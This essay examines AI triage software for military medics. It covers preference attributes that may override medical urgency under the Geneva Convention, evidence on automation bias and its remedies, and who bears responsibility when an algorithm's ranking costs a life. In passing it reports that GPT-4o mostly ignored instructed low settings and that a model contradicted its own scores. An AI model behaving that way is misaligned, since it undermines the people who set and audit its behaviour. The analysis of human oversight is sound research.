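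An attribute breaks the article if it can override medical urgency. Merit focus does so when a less urgent patient goes first because the more urgent one is to blame. Affiliation focus does so when a medic treats someone from her own unit before a more urgent casualty, whether that casualty is an enemy or a soldier from another unit of her army. A preference for patients likely to recover good functioning would do so by making a more urgent patient wait because he will be disabled. The personal-safety attribute and the choice between searching and staying are different, because a medic can weigh danger and decide where to go without ranking casualties by who they are.

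In military medicine, the pressure behind affiliation focus is called "dual loyalty", the conflict between a clinician's duties to patients and to the armed force. *Military healthcare ethics what is new* treats this conflict as central to the field and cites Michael Reade's argument that military clinicians should keep the same professional ethics as their civilian peers. A medic's affiliation score shows how far she puts her duty to the armed force first, and software aligned with her would give that duty the same priority.

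### Measuring a preference, breaking ties and forbidding

A defender can reply that measuring a preference does not endorse it, just as a psychologist who measures prejudice isn't recommending it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* draws on earlier literature and interviews with triage experts to choose attributes relevant to human trust and decision-making, so its list describes how people decide.

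This reply applies better to the questionnaires than to the software. Engineers build the algorithm to reproduce the measured preference, and a close match counts as success in the program. Cohn and colleagues themselves warn that personalized software may amplify individual biases, for example by giving patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They want it to complement military doctrine without overriding it.

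Another reply is that the attributes may only break ties. Dstl's description supports this for affiliation, since the British trial asked whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background when all the injuries were comparable. Dstl states no such condition for merit, and McVay and colleagues define both attributes without one. In *ALIGN*, the software treated the thief second once moral desert was set high, even though the thief had the worse injuries, so merit did more than break a tie.

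Software has to be deliberately designed to use an attribute only to break ties. Adding medical urgency as another attribute in a distance calculation like Kitware's isn't enough. In the invented example below, the targets are 1 for urgency and 0.9 for merit focus, and the software picks the option with the smaller total distance from them.

| | Urgency rating | Merit rating | Total distance from target |
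|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the gunman first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 |
| Treat the soldier first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |

The software picks the soldier even though urgency has the highest possible value in the target, because a large gap on merit outweighs a smaller one on urgency. To comply with Article 12, it would have to compare urgency first and consider other attributes only if the patients were equally urgent.

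How often two casualties tie depends on how finely the software measures urgency. One system that Cohn and colleagues tested sorted casualties into categories such as immediate, delayed, minimal and expectant (those unlikely to survive). Two men in the immediate category would count as tied even if one could last ten minutes and the other thirty. With categories that coarse, merit or affiliation could decide many cases where the casualties differ medically.

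Real ties also raise a legal difficulty. Article 12 gives no explicit rule for choosing which casualty to treat first, but a medic who always favours her own side in a tie is in effect distinguishing by nationality, which is hard to reconcile with the article's separate ban on doing so. Treating the nearest casualty first, or drawing lots, would avoid the problem.

The most practically useful reply is that a commander can forbid a preference that is explicit. A medic who favours her own unit may not know it, and her superiors may never find out. In software with an affiliation setting, the same preference is visible before anyone is wounded. DARPA's call asked for a draft certification model for algorithmic decision-makers by the end of the second phase, and such a model could exclude merit and affiliation altogether.

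The exclusion would have to be a fixed rule outside the language model. Turning the setting down would not be enough, because GPT-4o mostly failed to follow low settings when Chen and colleagues gave it a plain instruction. Testers could check the rule by giving the software pairs of cases with identical wounds but different uniforms. The software would fail the test if the order of treatment changed.

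Software that cannot use merit or affiliation would sometimes disagree with medics who favour their own unit, and based on In the Moment's finding, they would trust it less. If alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust, the average loss of trust may be small. It could be larger among medics with the strongest preferences, who might choose an unlawful version that agrees with them over a lawful one that doesn't. McVay and colleagues' design could measure this if it included a version of the software with this restriction and the option of delegating to neither.

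## Automation bias under time pressure

Sara Gerke, a law professor who studies medical AI, told the medical magazine Proto (2022) that people tend to just follow what an AI recommends, particularly in emergencies. She was commenting on DARPA's triage software while the agency was still reviewing bids from contractors. She also asked whether medics would have to obey the software when they disagree with it. Matt Turek, then the program's manager, acknowledged that the project was full of "cross-disciplinary challenges" but did not answer her question directly.

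If medics must follow the software's advice, their decisions will be only as accurate as that advice. If they may overrule it, the result depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad in the time they have. Automation bias makes them worse at this because they rely on the software instead of checking it. Software matched to a medic's own priorities may worsen the bias, because the medic is likely to trust it more.

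### Errors of commission and omission

Suppose an explosion wounds six people, and software ranks them for treatment by the only medic. It puts a man with a leg wound first, although his bleeding has stopped. The medic can see that his dressing is dry but treats him first anyway. This is an error of commission, which means following wrong advice despite evidence against it.

The software also fails to flag a woman who is bleeding internally. The medic would have noticed the woman's pale skin and fast pulse if she had checked all the casualties herself, but she examines only the people on the software's list. This is an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the machine did not point it out.

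### When review makes decisions worse

Where a right answer exists, three numbers determine what a human reviewer contributes. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the software is right, *c* the share of its wrong advice that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its right advice that she wrongly overrides. Then:

joint accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

The number of correct final decisions is the number of times a reviewer accepts correct advice plus the number of times she corrects wrong advice. Suppose the software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Suppose also that a hurried reviewer corrects 10% of the wrong advice and overrides 2% of the correct advice, while a careful reviewer corrects 50% of the wrong advice and overrides 5% of the correct advice.

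| | Wrong advice corrected (of 100) | Right advice overridden (of 900) | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Hurried reviewer | 10 | 18 | 892 |
| Careful reviewer | 50 | 45 | 905 |

The hurried reviewer makes the results slightly worse than if nobody had checked, because she rarely disagrees with the software and is more often wrong than right when she does. Even the careful reviewer adds only five right decisions per 1,000, because she wrongly overturns nearly as many decisions as she corrects.

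Review improves accuracy only if c/o is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the software's accuracy, c is the reviewer's chance of changing wrong advice, and o is her chance of changing right advice. If the software is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to change wrong advice as right advice. At 99%, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. If the careful reviewer kept the same habits at that level, accuracy would fall from the software's 99% to about 94.6%.

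The formula weights all mistakes equally, which favours leaving the software's advice unreviewed. If the mistakes a hurried reviewer corrects would have killed someone and the ones she introduces cause only a few minutes' delay, she may still do more good than harm. The comparison also assumes that someone has measured the software's accuracy in conditions like those the medic faces. If its accuracy drops to 70% in the field, the same reviewer raises it to 71.6%.

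### The flight-simulator experiments

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. For half of them, the computer announced events and recommended what to do. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers told these students that the computer could fail but the gauges and map were always right.

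In *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research, Skitka writes that students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or map in front of them showed otherwise.

Overall, however, the students with the computer did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. According to the published paper's abstract, students without the aid outperformed the others, but in the NASA figures they did so only on the events where the aid failed. In terms of the formula, *a* was 0.88, *o* was about 0.06 and *c* was 0.47, which gives a joint accuracy of 0.887. The computer therefore raised the students' accuracy by five points, but the students added less than one point to the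 accuracy of its advice alone.

The students underestimated the computer. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the computer let them offload responsibility for the task.

Skitka then tested whether people look at conflicting evidence and dismiss it, or never look. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane on which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, and each time the experimenters stated how reliable the two sources were. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer and went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people had made errors in the simulator because they didn't check. This is a concern for hurried medics, who have little time to check.

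Professional pilots also made these errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

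### Workload and haste

Aviation Today lists habits that could produce these errors: taking the route of least mental effort, working less hard when someone else shares the task, and deferring to authority, including that of a computer that seems better informed. A heavy workload makes the first more tempting. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people monitor automation less well when manual tasks compete for their attention. This affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. A medic faces the same competing demands when she presses on one casualty's wound while reading a screen about the next.

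The evidence on haste is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. They did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate, each time with a time limit on half of the images. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

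The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting answers were further from the truth. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). In the reversals, average reliance was 0.58 without a time limit and 0.65 with one. Another analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found a statistically significant rise in reliance under time pressure across the whole experiment.

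The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. But measured against the 25% threshold, the experts changed 38 answers from right to wrong after seeing its advice, and only 29 from wrong to right. Some of these answers would probably have changed from one session to the next even without the AI. The experts always worked alone first, and no comparison group repeated the task without advice, so those changes can't be separated from the AI's effect.

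Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier results. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. Reading and weighing advice also takes time, so time pressure could increase or decrease reliance. A medic in a hurry will probably rely more on the automation if reading the screen is quicker than looking at the patient, and less if it is slower.

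### A good track record

People have reason to stop checking a tool that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

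Those last figures are values of *c*, the share of wrong advice that people correct. If the software is right 90% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would be more accurate than the software alone only if they overrode less than 2.2% of its correct advice. For the very experienced ones, the limit is about 5%.

Every radiologist started with ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from those suggestions. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites a more direct comparison, in which people whose first suggestion was correct relied on the AI more than people whose first suggestion was incorrect.

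Habit may lead people to delegate more to an AI, regardless of how much they trust it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 engineering students to judge an AI's answers about seven videos. After each video, the students said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully. With each successive video, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by 22%, even after the researchers adjusted for how much the students trusted the AI. Still, the students chose verification in 58.7% of cases and full delegation in far fewer. They were stating intentions and had time to think, so the results may overstate how often people would verify an AI's output in an emergency.

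Bad experiences don't necessarily correct automation bias. Parakh and Feigh had 26 civilians command a simulated naval battle, with 30 seconds for each decision and two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. When a game went badly, players often couldn't work out which decisions had caused the loss, so they changed how they used the wrong adviser. A medic who learns days later that a casualty died faces the same difficulty, because the cause might have been the software's ranking, her own treatment or the delay in evacuation.

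### Evidence from security and medicine

The largest experiment in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants switched their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice.

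The predicted rate of switching was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. A short familiarization course could therefore leave medics at the moderate level, where switching was most common and people know enough to feel comfortable with AI but not enough to question it. However, these rates compare different people at one moment, so they do not show how one person changes with training.

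Harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI. Participants had 7 seconds instead of 10 in those rounds, but the images also hid more of the aircraft, so the rise could reflect haste, poor visibility or both. The rise was slightly larger, at about 4 points, when the advice came from a human analyst, which suggests that people under pressure lean on advice in general and not only on machines.

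Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for military personnel because fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification. The argument is weaker for triage, since medics train for it and have patients in front of them. Like the experiments, real military accidents suggest automation bias, though they can't isolate it as the cause. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, after an error in the automated system combined with a practice of defaulting to its settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also study air-defence incidents and warn that the bias erodes a user's ability to control a system meaningfully.

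Medical researchers have tested language models more directly. A 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether errors in ChatGPT's advice would harm the diagnoses of physicians who had training in AI and could choose whether to consult it. Some received error-free advice, and others received advice with deliberate errors. In a separate study of 223 health professionals, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level participants reached without advice.

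### Moral choices have no gauge to check

All these experiments count errors, which requires a right answer. The checkpoint case has none, so *a*, *c* and *o* have no values there. Researchers can still measure how far advice moves people from what they would have chosen on their own. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

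Suppose a medic rates the soldier's priority at 8 out of 10, then sees that the software rates it at 4 and changes her rating to 6. She has moved 2 of the 4 points towards the software's rating, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of cancer risk in which family doctors moved about 54%.

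On factual questions, it is generally reasonable to move about halfway toward a well-intentioned adviser's independent estimate, because averaging tends to cancel out errors. This reasoning doesn't apply to the checkpoint. When two people disagree about whether guilt should count, the midpoint between their views is no more likely to be right than either view, so a weight of 0.5 on the advice can't be called too high or too low.

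The medic also has nothing to check the advice against, whereas the students in the flight simulator could have looked at gauges that were always right. She can check a pulse, or who fired the shots, but no instrument shows whether the soldier should go first. She can only think it through, and that takes time. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. If this holds for moral questions, deference should be strongest on the choices that In the Moment was designed for.

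Automation bias is harder to detect when the software is matched to a medic's own views. Weight of advice, a measure of reliance, divides the change in her judgment by the difference between the advice and her initial judgment. If the advice equals her initial judgment, that difference is zero and the measure is undefined. Her choices would look the same whether she was thinking for herself or copying the screen. The difference would appear only when the software departed from her views, for example because it had misread who attacked whom.

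An experiment could test for automation bias by randomly assigning the software's advice to medics who must quickly decide whether to treat a wounded soldier or a wounded gunman first. Suppose 70% of medics treat the soldier first when the software recommends it, but only 40% do so when it recommends the gunman. Then the choices of at least 30 in every 100 medics depend on the recommendation. Researchers could ask the medics again the next day, without time pressure, to see whether they stand by those choices. A medic who goes back to her original view was probably deferring to the software, while one who keeps the new view may have learned something, such as that the law requires her to treat the more urgent casualty first.

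Defenders of In the Moment have a good reply. The comparison treats the medic's unaided choice as her real judgment, but a choice made in ten seconds after a sleepless night may not reflect her values very well. Her software profile comes from questions she answered in calmer conditions, so if she follows it under fire, she may be deferring to her own considered view. This reply depends on the profile being accurate and on the calm scenarios having raised the considerations she now faces. It also applies only to her values, because her earlier answers contain no information about the casualties in front of her. She still has to notice if the software assesses them incorrectly.

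### Ignoring good advice

People can also rely on software too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. Physicians with access to it gained only a small part of that advantage, whether because they rejected its answers or asked it the wrong questions.

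In the formula, under-reliance is a high value of *o*. Suppose a suspicious medic corrects half of the software's mistakes, as the careful reviewer does, but also overrides 20% of its right advice. If the software is right 90% of the time, joint accuracy falls to 77%, a much larger loss than the hurried reviewer causes. A warning that only made medics more distrustful would raise both *c* and *o*, and could easily do more harm than the bias it was meant to correct.

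Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their unaided answers relied less on the AI. This protects patients when the AI's advice is wrong but harms them when it is right, so medics need to be able to tell good advice from bad. Horowitz and Kahn found some sign that knowledge of AI helps with this. Among participants who had done badly in practice rounds, those who knew more about AI were better at switching when the advice was right and keeping their own answer when it was wrong, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

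### Training and reminders

Skitka tested the most obvious remedies on 144 students in the same flight simulator, some working alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could check the computer's instructions, told another that they must, and taught a third about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

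Neither the order to verify, nor the on-screen reminder, nor a second crew member made a significant difference. Teaching students about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. It had no effect on omissions, which give people no instruction to question and no signal that a check is due. Alberdi et al. (2009) add that the word "over-reliance" suggests a single cause for errors that have several, and that training and new procedures don't address all of them.

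Holding people accountable for mistakes has had mixed results too. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making some of the professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked more and made fewer errors. But that finding came from an analysis after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

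Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice is not enough, which suggests that the kind of experience matters. If early success makes people complacent, trainers should include wrong advice from the first session, so that medics never see a long run of perfect recommendations. This takes no time in the field, but trainers would have to avoid including so many errors that medics began to ignore the software.

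### Remedies that take time at the bedside

The design of a decision aid can direct a medic's attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. In a 2026 randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

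The trial can't show which of the two signals helped. The traffic light is also automated advice, and a physician may come to trust a green light as readily as she trusted the original recommendation. If all the models make the same mistake about hidden bleeding, the light will be green when she needs a warning. For a moral choice, the light could show only whether the models agree.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

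Another option is to have the medic decide before she sees the advice. This makes her look at the casualties for herself, so it could reduce errors of omission as well as commission. It also records her unaided choice, which researchers need to measure a shift in moral judgment. It does not stop advice from influencing decisions, since Horowitz and Kahn's participants all answered first and still switched 23% of the time. Their study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much answering first helped.

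Designers can also add deliberate friction, such as a short delay before the medic can accept a recommendation, or a requirement to enter the casualty's pulse. But if the medic has to justify overruling the software and can accept its advice with one tap, the design encourages her to agree.

In triage, each remedy makes the people still waiting wait longer. In the invented example below, a medic has ten casualties and needs 20 seconds to assess each one on her own. With no remedy in place, she would accept the software's advice immediately.

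| Remedy | Extra time per casualty | Extra wait for the tenth casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Five-second delay before accepting | 5 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Checking and entering a pulse | 10 seconds | 1 minute 30 seconds |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Full assessment of three flagged casualties only | 20 seconds for each of the three | 1 minute, if all three come earlier |

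The careful reviewer gets 13 more decisions right per 1,000 than the hurried one, or about one more in every 77. If careful review takes 20 seconds longer per casualty, each additional right decision takes about 26 minutes of the medic's time. A hospital with a steady flow of patients might accept that, but a lone medic with ten casualties probably could not. She would do better to save her full attention for the few cases where the software is uncertain or its ranking contradicts what she can see.

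## Who is responsible when the algorithm's choice costs a life

A medic who gives her full attention only to a few doubtful cases will accept the software's ranking in the others, and some of those rankings will be wrong. Suppose the checkpoint gunman is an enemy soldier who is losing blood faster than the man he shot, so the Geneva Convention requires the medic to treat him first. The software ranks him second, and he dies while she is treating the other man. His family and the medic's superiors want to know who is to blame.

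Responsibility depends on why the software ranked the wounded gunman second. In one version of the case, the target profile had a high merit focus, and the distance calculation gave his guilt more weight than his wound. The people who chose the profile and the formula are then responsible. In another version, the profile and the calculation were sound, but the language model wrongly inferred from his silence that he was stable. No test had revealed this error, so there may be nobody to blame.

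Some deaths in triage don't raise the question of who is responsible. If the software had put the gunman first and the other man had died waiting, the medic's side would have lost a soldier but might have done nothing wrong.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons and drew a stronger conclusion. Taken together, their reasoning runs as follows:

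1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system makes a harmful choice that nobody intended or could predict, its makers and users lacked that control and foresight.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.
5. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths a war causes.
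6. So armies should not let such systems make choices that cost lives.

Matthias uses the operating manual to explain the link between control and blame. A manual states what a machine will do, so a person who runs the machine within those limits controls it and is responsible for the results. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

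Matthias traces the loss of control to several causes. Programmers can't tell from a neural network's internal numbers what it has learned, a machine that keeps learning changes after they have tested it, and it often acts where they can't see it. In the Moment's software need not change after testing. Kitware's method, for example, doesn't require the language model to keep learning in the field. Testers can examine the same software that medics will use, which gives its makers more foresight than the lift's manufacturer had, although testers still can't try every way a medic might describe a wound.

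Sparrow defends the third premise by arguing that a machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that it can be punished only if its suffering moves people as human suffering does. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put a moral person in danger.

Sparrow bases the fifth premise, that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, on respect. He argues that killing an enemy without anyone answering for it treats him like vermin, and that his relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also has a practical basis, since nobody can prosecute a war crime without a suspect. Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave no one responsible for the deaths they cause.

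Sparrow is writing about killing, however, and triage software doesn't kill anyone. The guard who shot the gunman is responsible for the shot, whatever the software did later. But the guard can't tell the family why the gunman had to wait for treatment. The fifth premise therefore applies to triage only if the duty to answer for a death covers withheld treatment. It plausibly does, since the law of war regulates the order in which the wounded are treated.

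Sparrow's main example fits In the Moment less well. He imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. By his definition, an autonomous agent pursues ends that are in some sense its own, whereas In the Moment's software is meant to pursue the ends of the person it copies. If it fails to do so, that looks more like a malfunction than a decision. Sparrow himself says that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon remains responsible, as she would for artillery shells that land off target.

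### Blame, explanation and payment

The gunman's family may want someone punished, or an explanation, or money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four forms of responsibility, and AI can leave a gap in each:

- **Culpability** is blame for wrongdoing, based on what a person intended, knew or controlled. There is a gap if everyone involved in the gunman's death has a legitimate excuse.
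- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. There is a gap if the medic can't tell anyone why the gunman came second, because she doesn't know how the software ranked him.
- **Public accountability** is the duty of officials to explain their conduct to a body that can judge it, such as a court or parliament. There is a gap if the army can't explain the ranking because a contractor keeps the software's workings secret.
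- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm in the first place. There is a gap if the engineers assume that medics will catch errors while the medics assume that the engineers have removed them.

Legal liability overlaps with culpability but can exist without it. Serious crimes usually require intention, knowledge or recklessness, while some civil laws make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss compensation as one purpose of blaming people. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report that lists a separate "compensation gap". Listing it separately is useful because the gunman's family could receive money when nobody was to blame, or receive nothing even though an officer was punished.

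These responsibility gaps can arise even with simple software that does not learn. Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where many people each contribute a little to a harm, but none did enough to deserve the blame. The In the Moment program divides its work among several contractors, and a commander might then choose the profile. If each does a reasonable job but the combination fails, there may be no one who deserves the blame.

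### What each person controlled and foresaw

The medic was there, so she is the obvious candidate for responsibility. If she could feel the gunman's pulse failing and was free to start with him, she had both control and foresight, and her failure to check the software's advice may have been a fault. She is less responsible if she had only seconds to decide or had orders to follow the ranking. A soldier with little medical training, one of the intended users in DARPA's call, might not recognize the error. Matthias raises this problem about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. The software is used because no expert is available, so no expert can check its answers.

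Even a competent human's approval doesn't fully settle who is responsible. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who fires because an AI has labelled an aircraft as hostile. The pilot made the final decision, but it rested on the AI's earlier decision that the aircraft was hostile.

A commander has more control because she decided to field the software, and DARPA's call treats her as the person likely to answer for the software's decisions. Suppose the software misranks 1% of casualties in tests, and she expects 2,000 casualties. She can foresee about 20 misrankings but can't know that the gunman will be among them. Matthias thinks such statistics don't help settle responsibility, because they don't rule out any particular error. Yet an artillery officer can't know which shell will go astray either, and armies hold her responsible for firing.

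It makes more sense to hold the commander responsible for accepting the risk, and to blame her only if the risk was not worth taking. If unaided medics misrank 3% of casualties and the software misranks 1%, she could expect it to reduce the number misranked from 60 to 20 in every 2,000, which is a good justification for using it. Her justification would be much weaker if the 1% came from tests in a quiet laboratory and she never asked how the software performed under fire.

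The developers' blame differs sharply between the two versions of the case. If the formula let guilt outweigh urgency, they could have discovered this with a few lines of arithmetic. If the model misread the gunman's silence, their blame depends on how carefully they tested it. Sparrow argues that makers who disclose a limitation pass responsibility to those who use the system anyway. This is fair only if the disclosure is more specific than a warning that the model may make mistakes. A commander could act on a warning that it sometimes classifies unconscious casualties as stable.

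The state approved the program, wrote the rules and paid the contractors, and it will still exist after the officers have retired. It can apologize and pay compensation, but nobody can imprison it. Because many officials act for it, the problem of many hands also returns. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) approaches the question through collective responsibility and the design of institutions. He would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop but allow some with a human on the loop, under restrictive conditions.

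With In the Moment, responsibility might also fall on the person whose attributes the software copied, a candidate Matthias and Sparrow did not consider. She controlled her answers to the scenarios, but perhaps not who would use her profile or where. If she thought she was helping researchers study how medics decide, blaming her for the gunman's death would be like blaming someone for answering a survey honestly. If she agreed to let a whole brigade use her profile, knowing that it gave patients' guilt priority over their wounds, she shares responsibility for deaths that result from that priority. She isn't responsible for the misreading, because the model's ability to interpret medical descriptions did not come from her.

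A profile that averages several experts may not represent anyone's values. If two experts have a merit focus of 0.2 and a third has 0.8, the average is 0.4. None of them would defend that figure as her own view, but the person who approved it would have to.

There is a better case for holding the medic responsible when the profile is her own. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control of such systems, and responsibility for them, by using them to extend their will instead of replacing it. Software that applied the medic's settled priorities would extend her will as far as her values are concerned. It would not do so if it misread a wound and ranked a dying man second for treatment, because she never wanted that.

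### Blaming the nearest person

An inquiry may also blame someone who had too little control. Danaher describes what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human user of a technology absorbs the blame, which protects the people who own and control it. Danaher's example is automated driving, where people may blame users who had no say in how the system was designed or run.

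A medic in the loop could easily end up in this position. The software's log might record that she accepted the ranking at 14:02 and that the gunman died at 14:20, but not that she had six seconds to decide or that a superior had reprimanded her the day before for overruling the software. Holding whoever approves a ranking responsible for it would formally close the responsibility gap, but it would blame her for something she barely controlled. Sparrow sees the same danger for commanders. If an army always blames the commanding officer, someone answers for the enemy's dead, but the army may do that officer a grave injustice.

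Better records could reduce both dangers. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department academic centre, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI can make them easier to trace by recording the information considered and the options rejected. In this view, an audit trail provides the evidence to hold a commander to account. This is a good reply to the worry about explanations, since an exhausted medic may not remember why she made a choice.

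However, a record of what the software produced may not explain its choice. When a model in Chen and colleagues' tests contradicted its own scores, an investigator reading those scores would have expected the opposite recommendation. A useful record would also have to show how long the medic had, what she could see, whether she was free to overrule the software, and who approved the profile and the version of the model she used.

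### Whether the gap exists

Some philosophers reject the premise that nobody has enough control to be responsible. In their view, a commander controls a harm if it depends on her order, even if she can't choose or predict the victim. A man who fires into a crowd, for example, is responsible for whomever he hits. This reply is strong for weapons, because a weapon kept in storage kills nobody. It is harder to apply to triage. If the commander withholds the software, someone else has to rank the casualties, and a patient who died because the software put another man first would also have died if a medic had made the same choice.

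Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarizes his argument, either responsibility leads back to some human, in which case nothing is missing, or it doesn't, in which case the demand for someone to blame was a mistake. The second half is right about pure accidents, but it leaves out a change that delegation can cause. If a medic had ranked the gunman second on her own judgment, his family could have demanded her reasons and resented her for them. If software makes the choice, they may be able to do neither, because other people decided to delegate it.

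How much this loss matters depends partly on how important resentment and similar feelings are in holding people responsible. *Responsibility gaps and technology* identifies this as a key open question and concludes that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) finds the concept of a responsibility gap defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Distinguishing knowledge from control would help a triage inquiry, because better records could identify an overlooked culprit but couldn't give anyone control they lacked at the time.

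Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but doubts that they matter much. *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne, 2025) describes his view to criticize it. Königs holds that careless or malicious people remain blameworthy however autonomous their machine is, so a gap can arise only when everyone has behaved well. If he is right, developers still have a reason to be careful.

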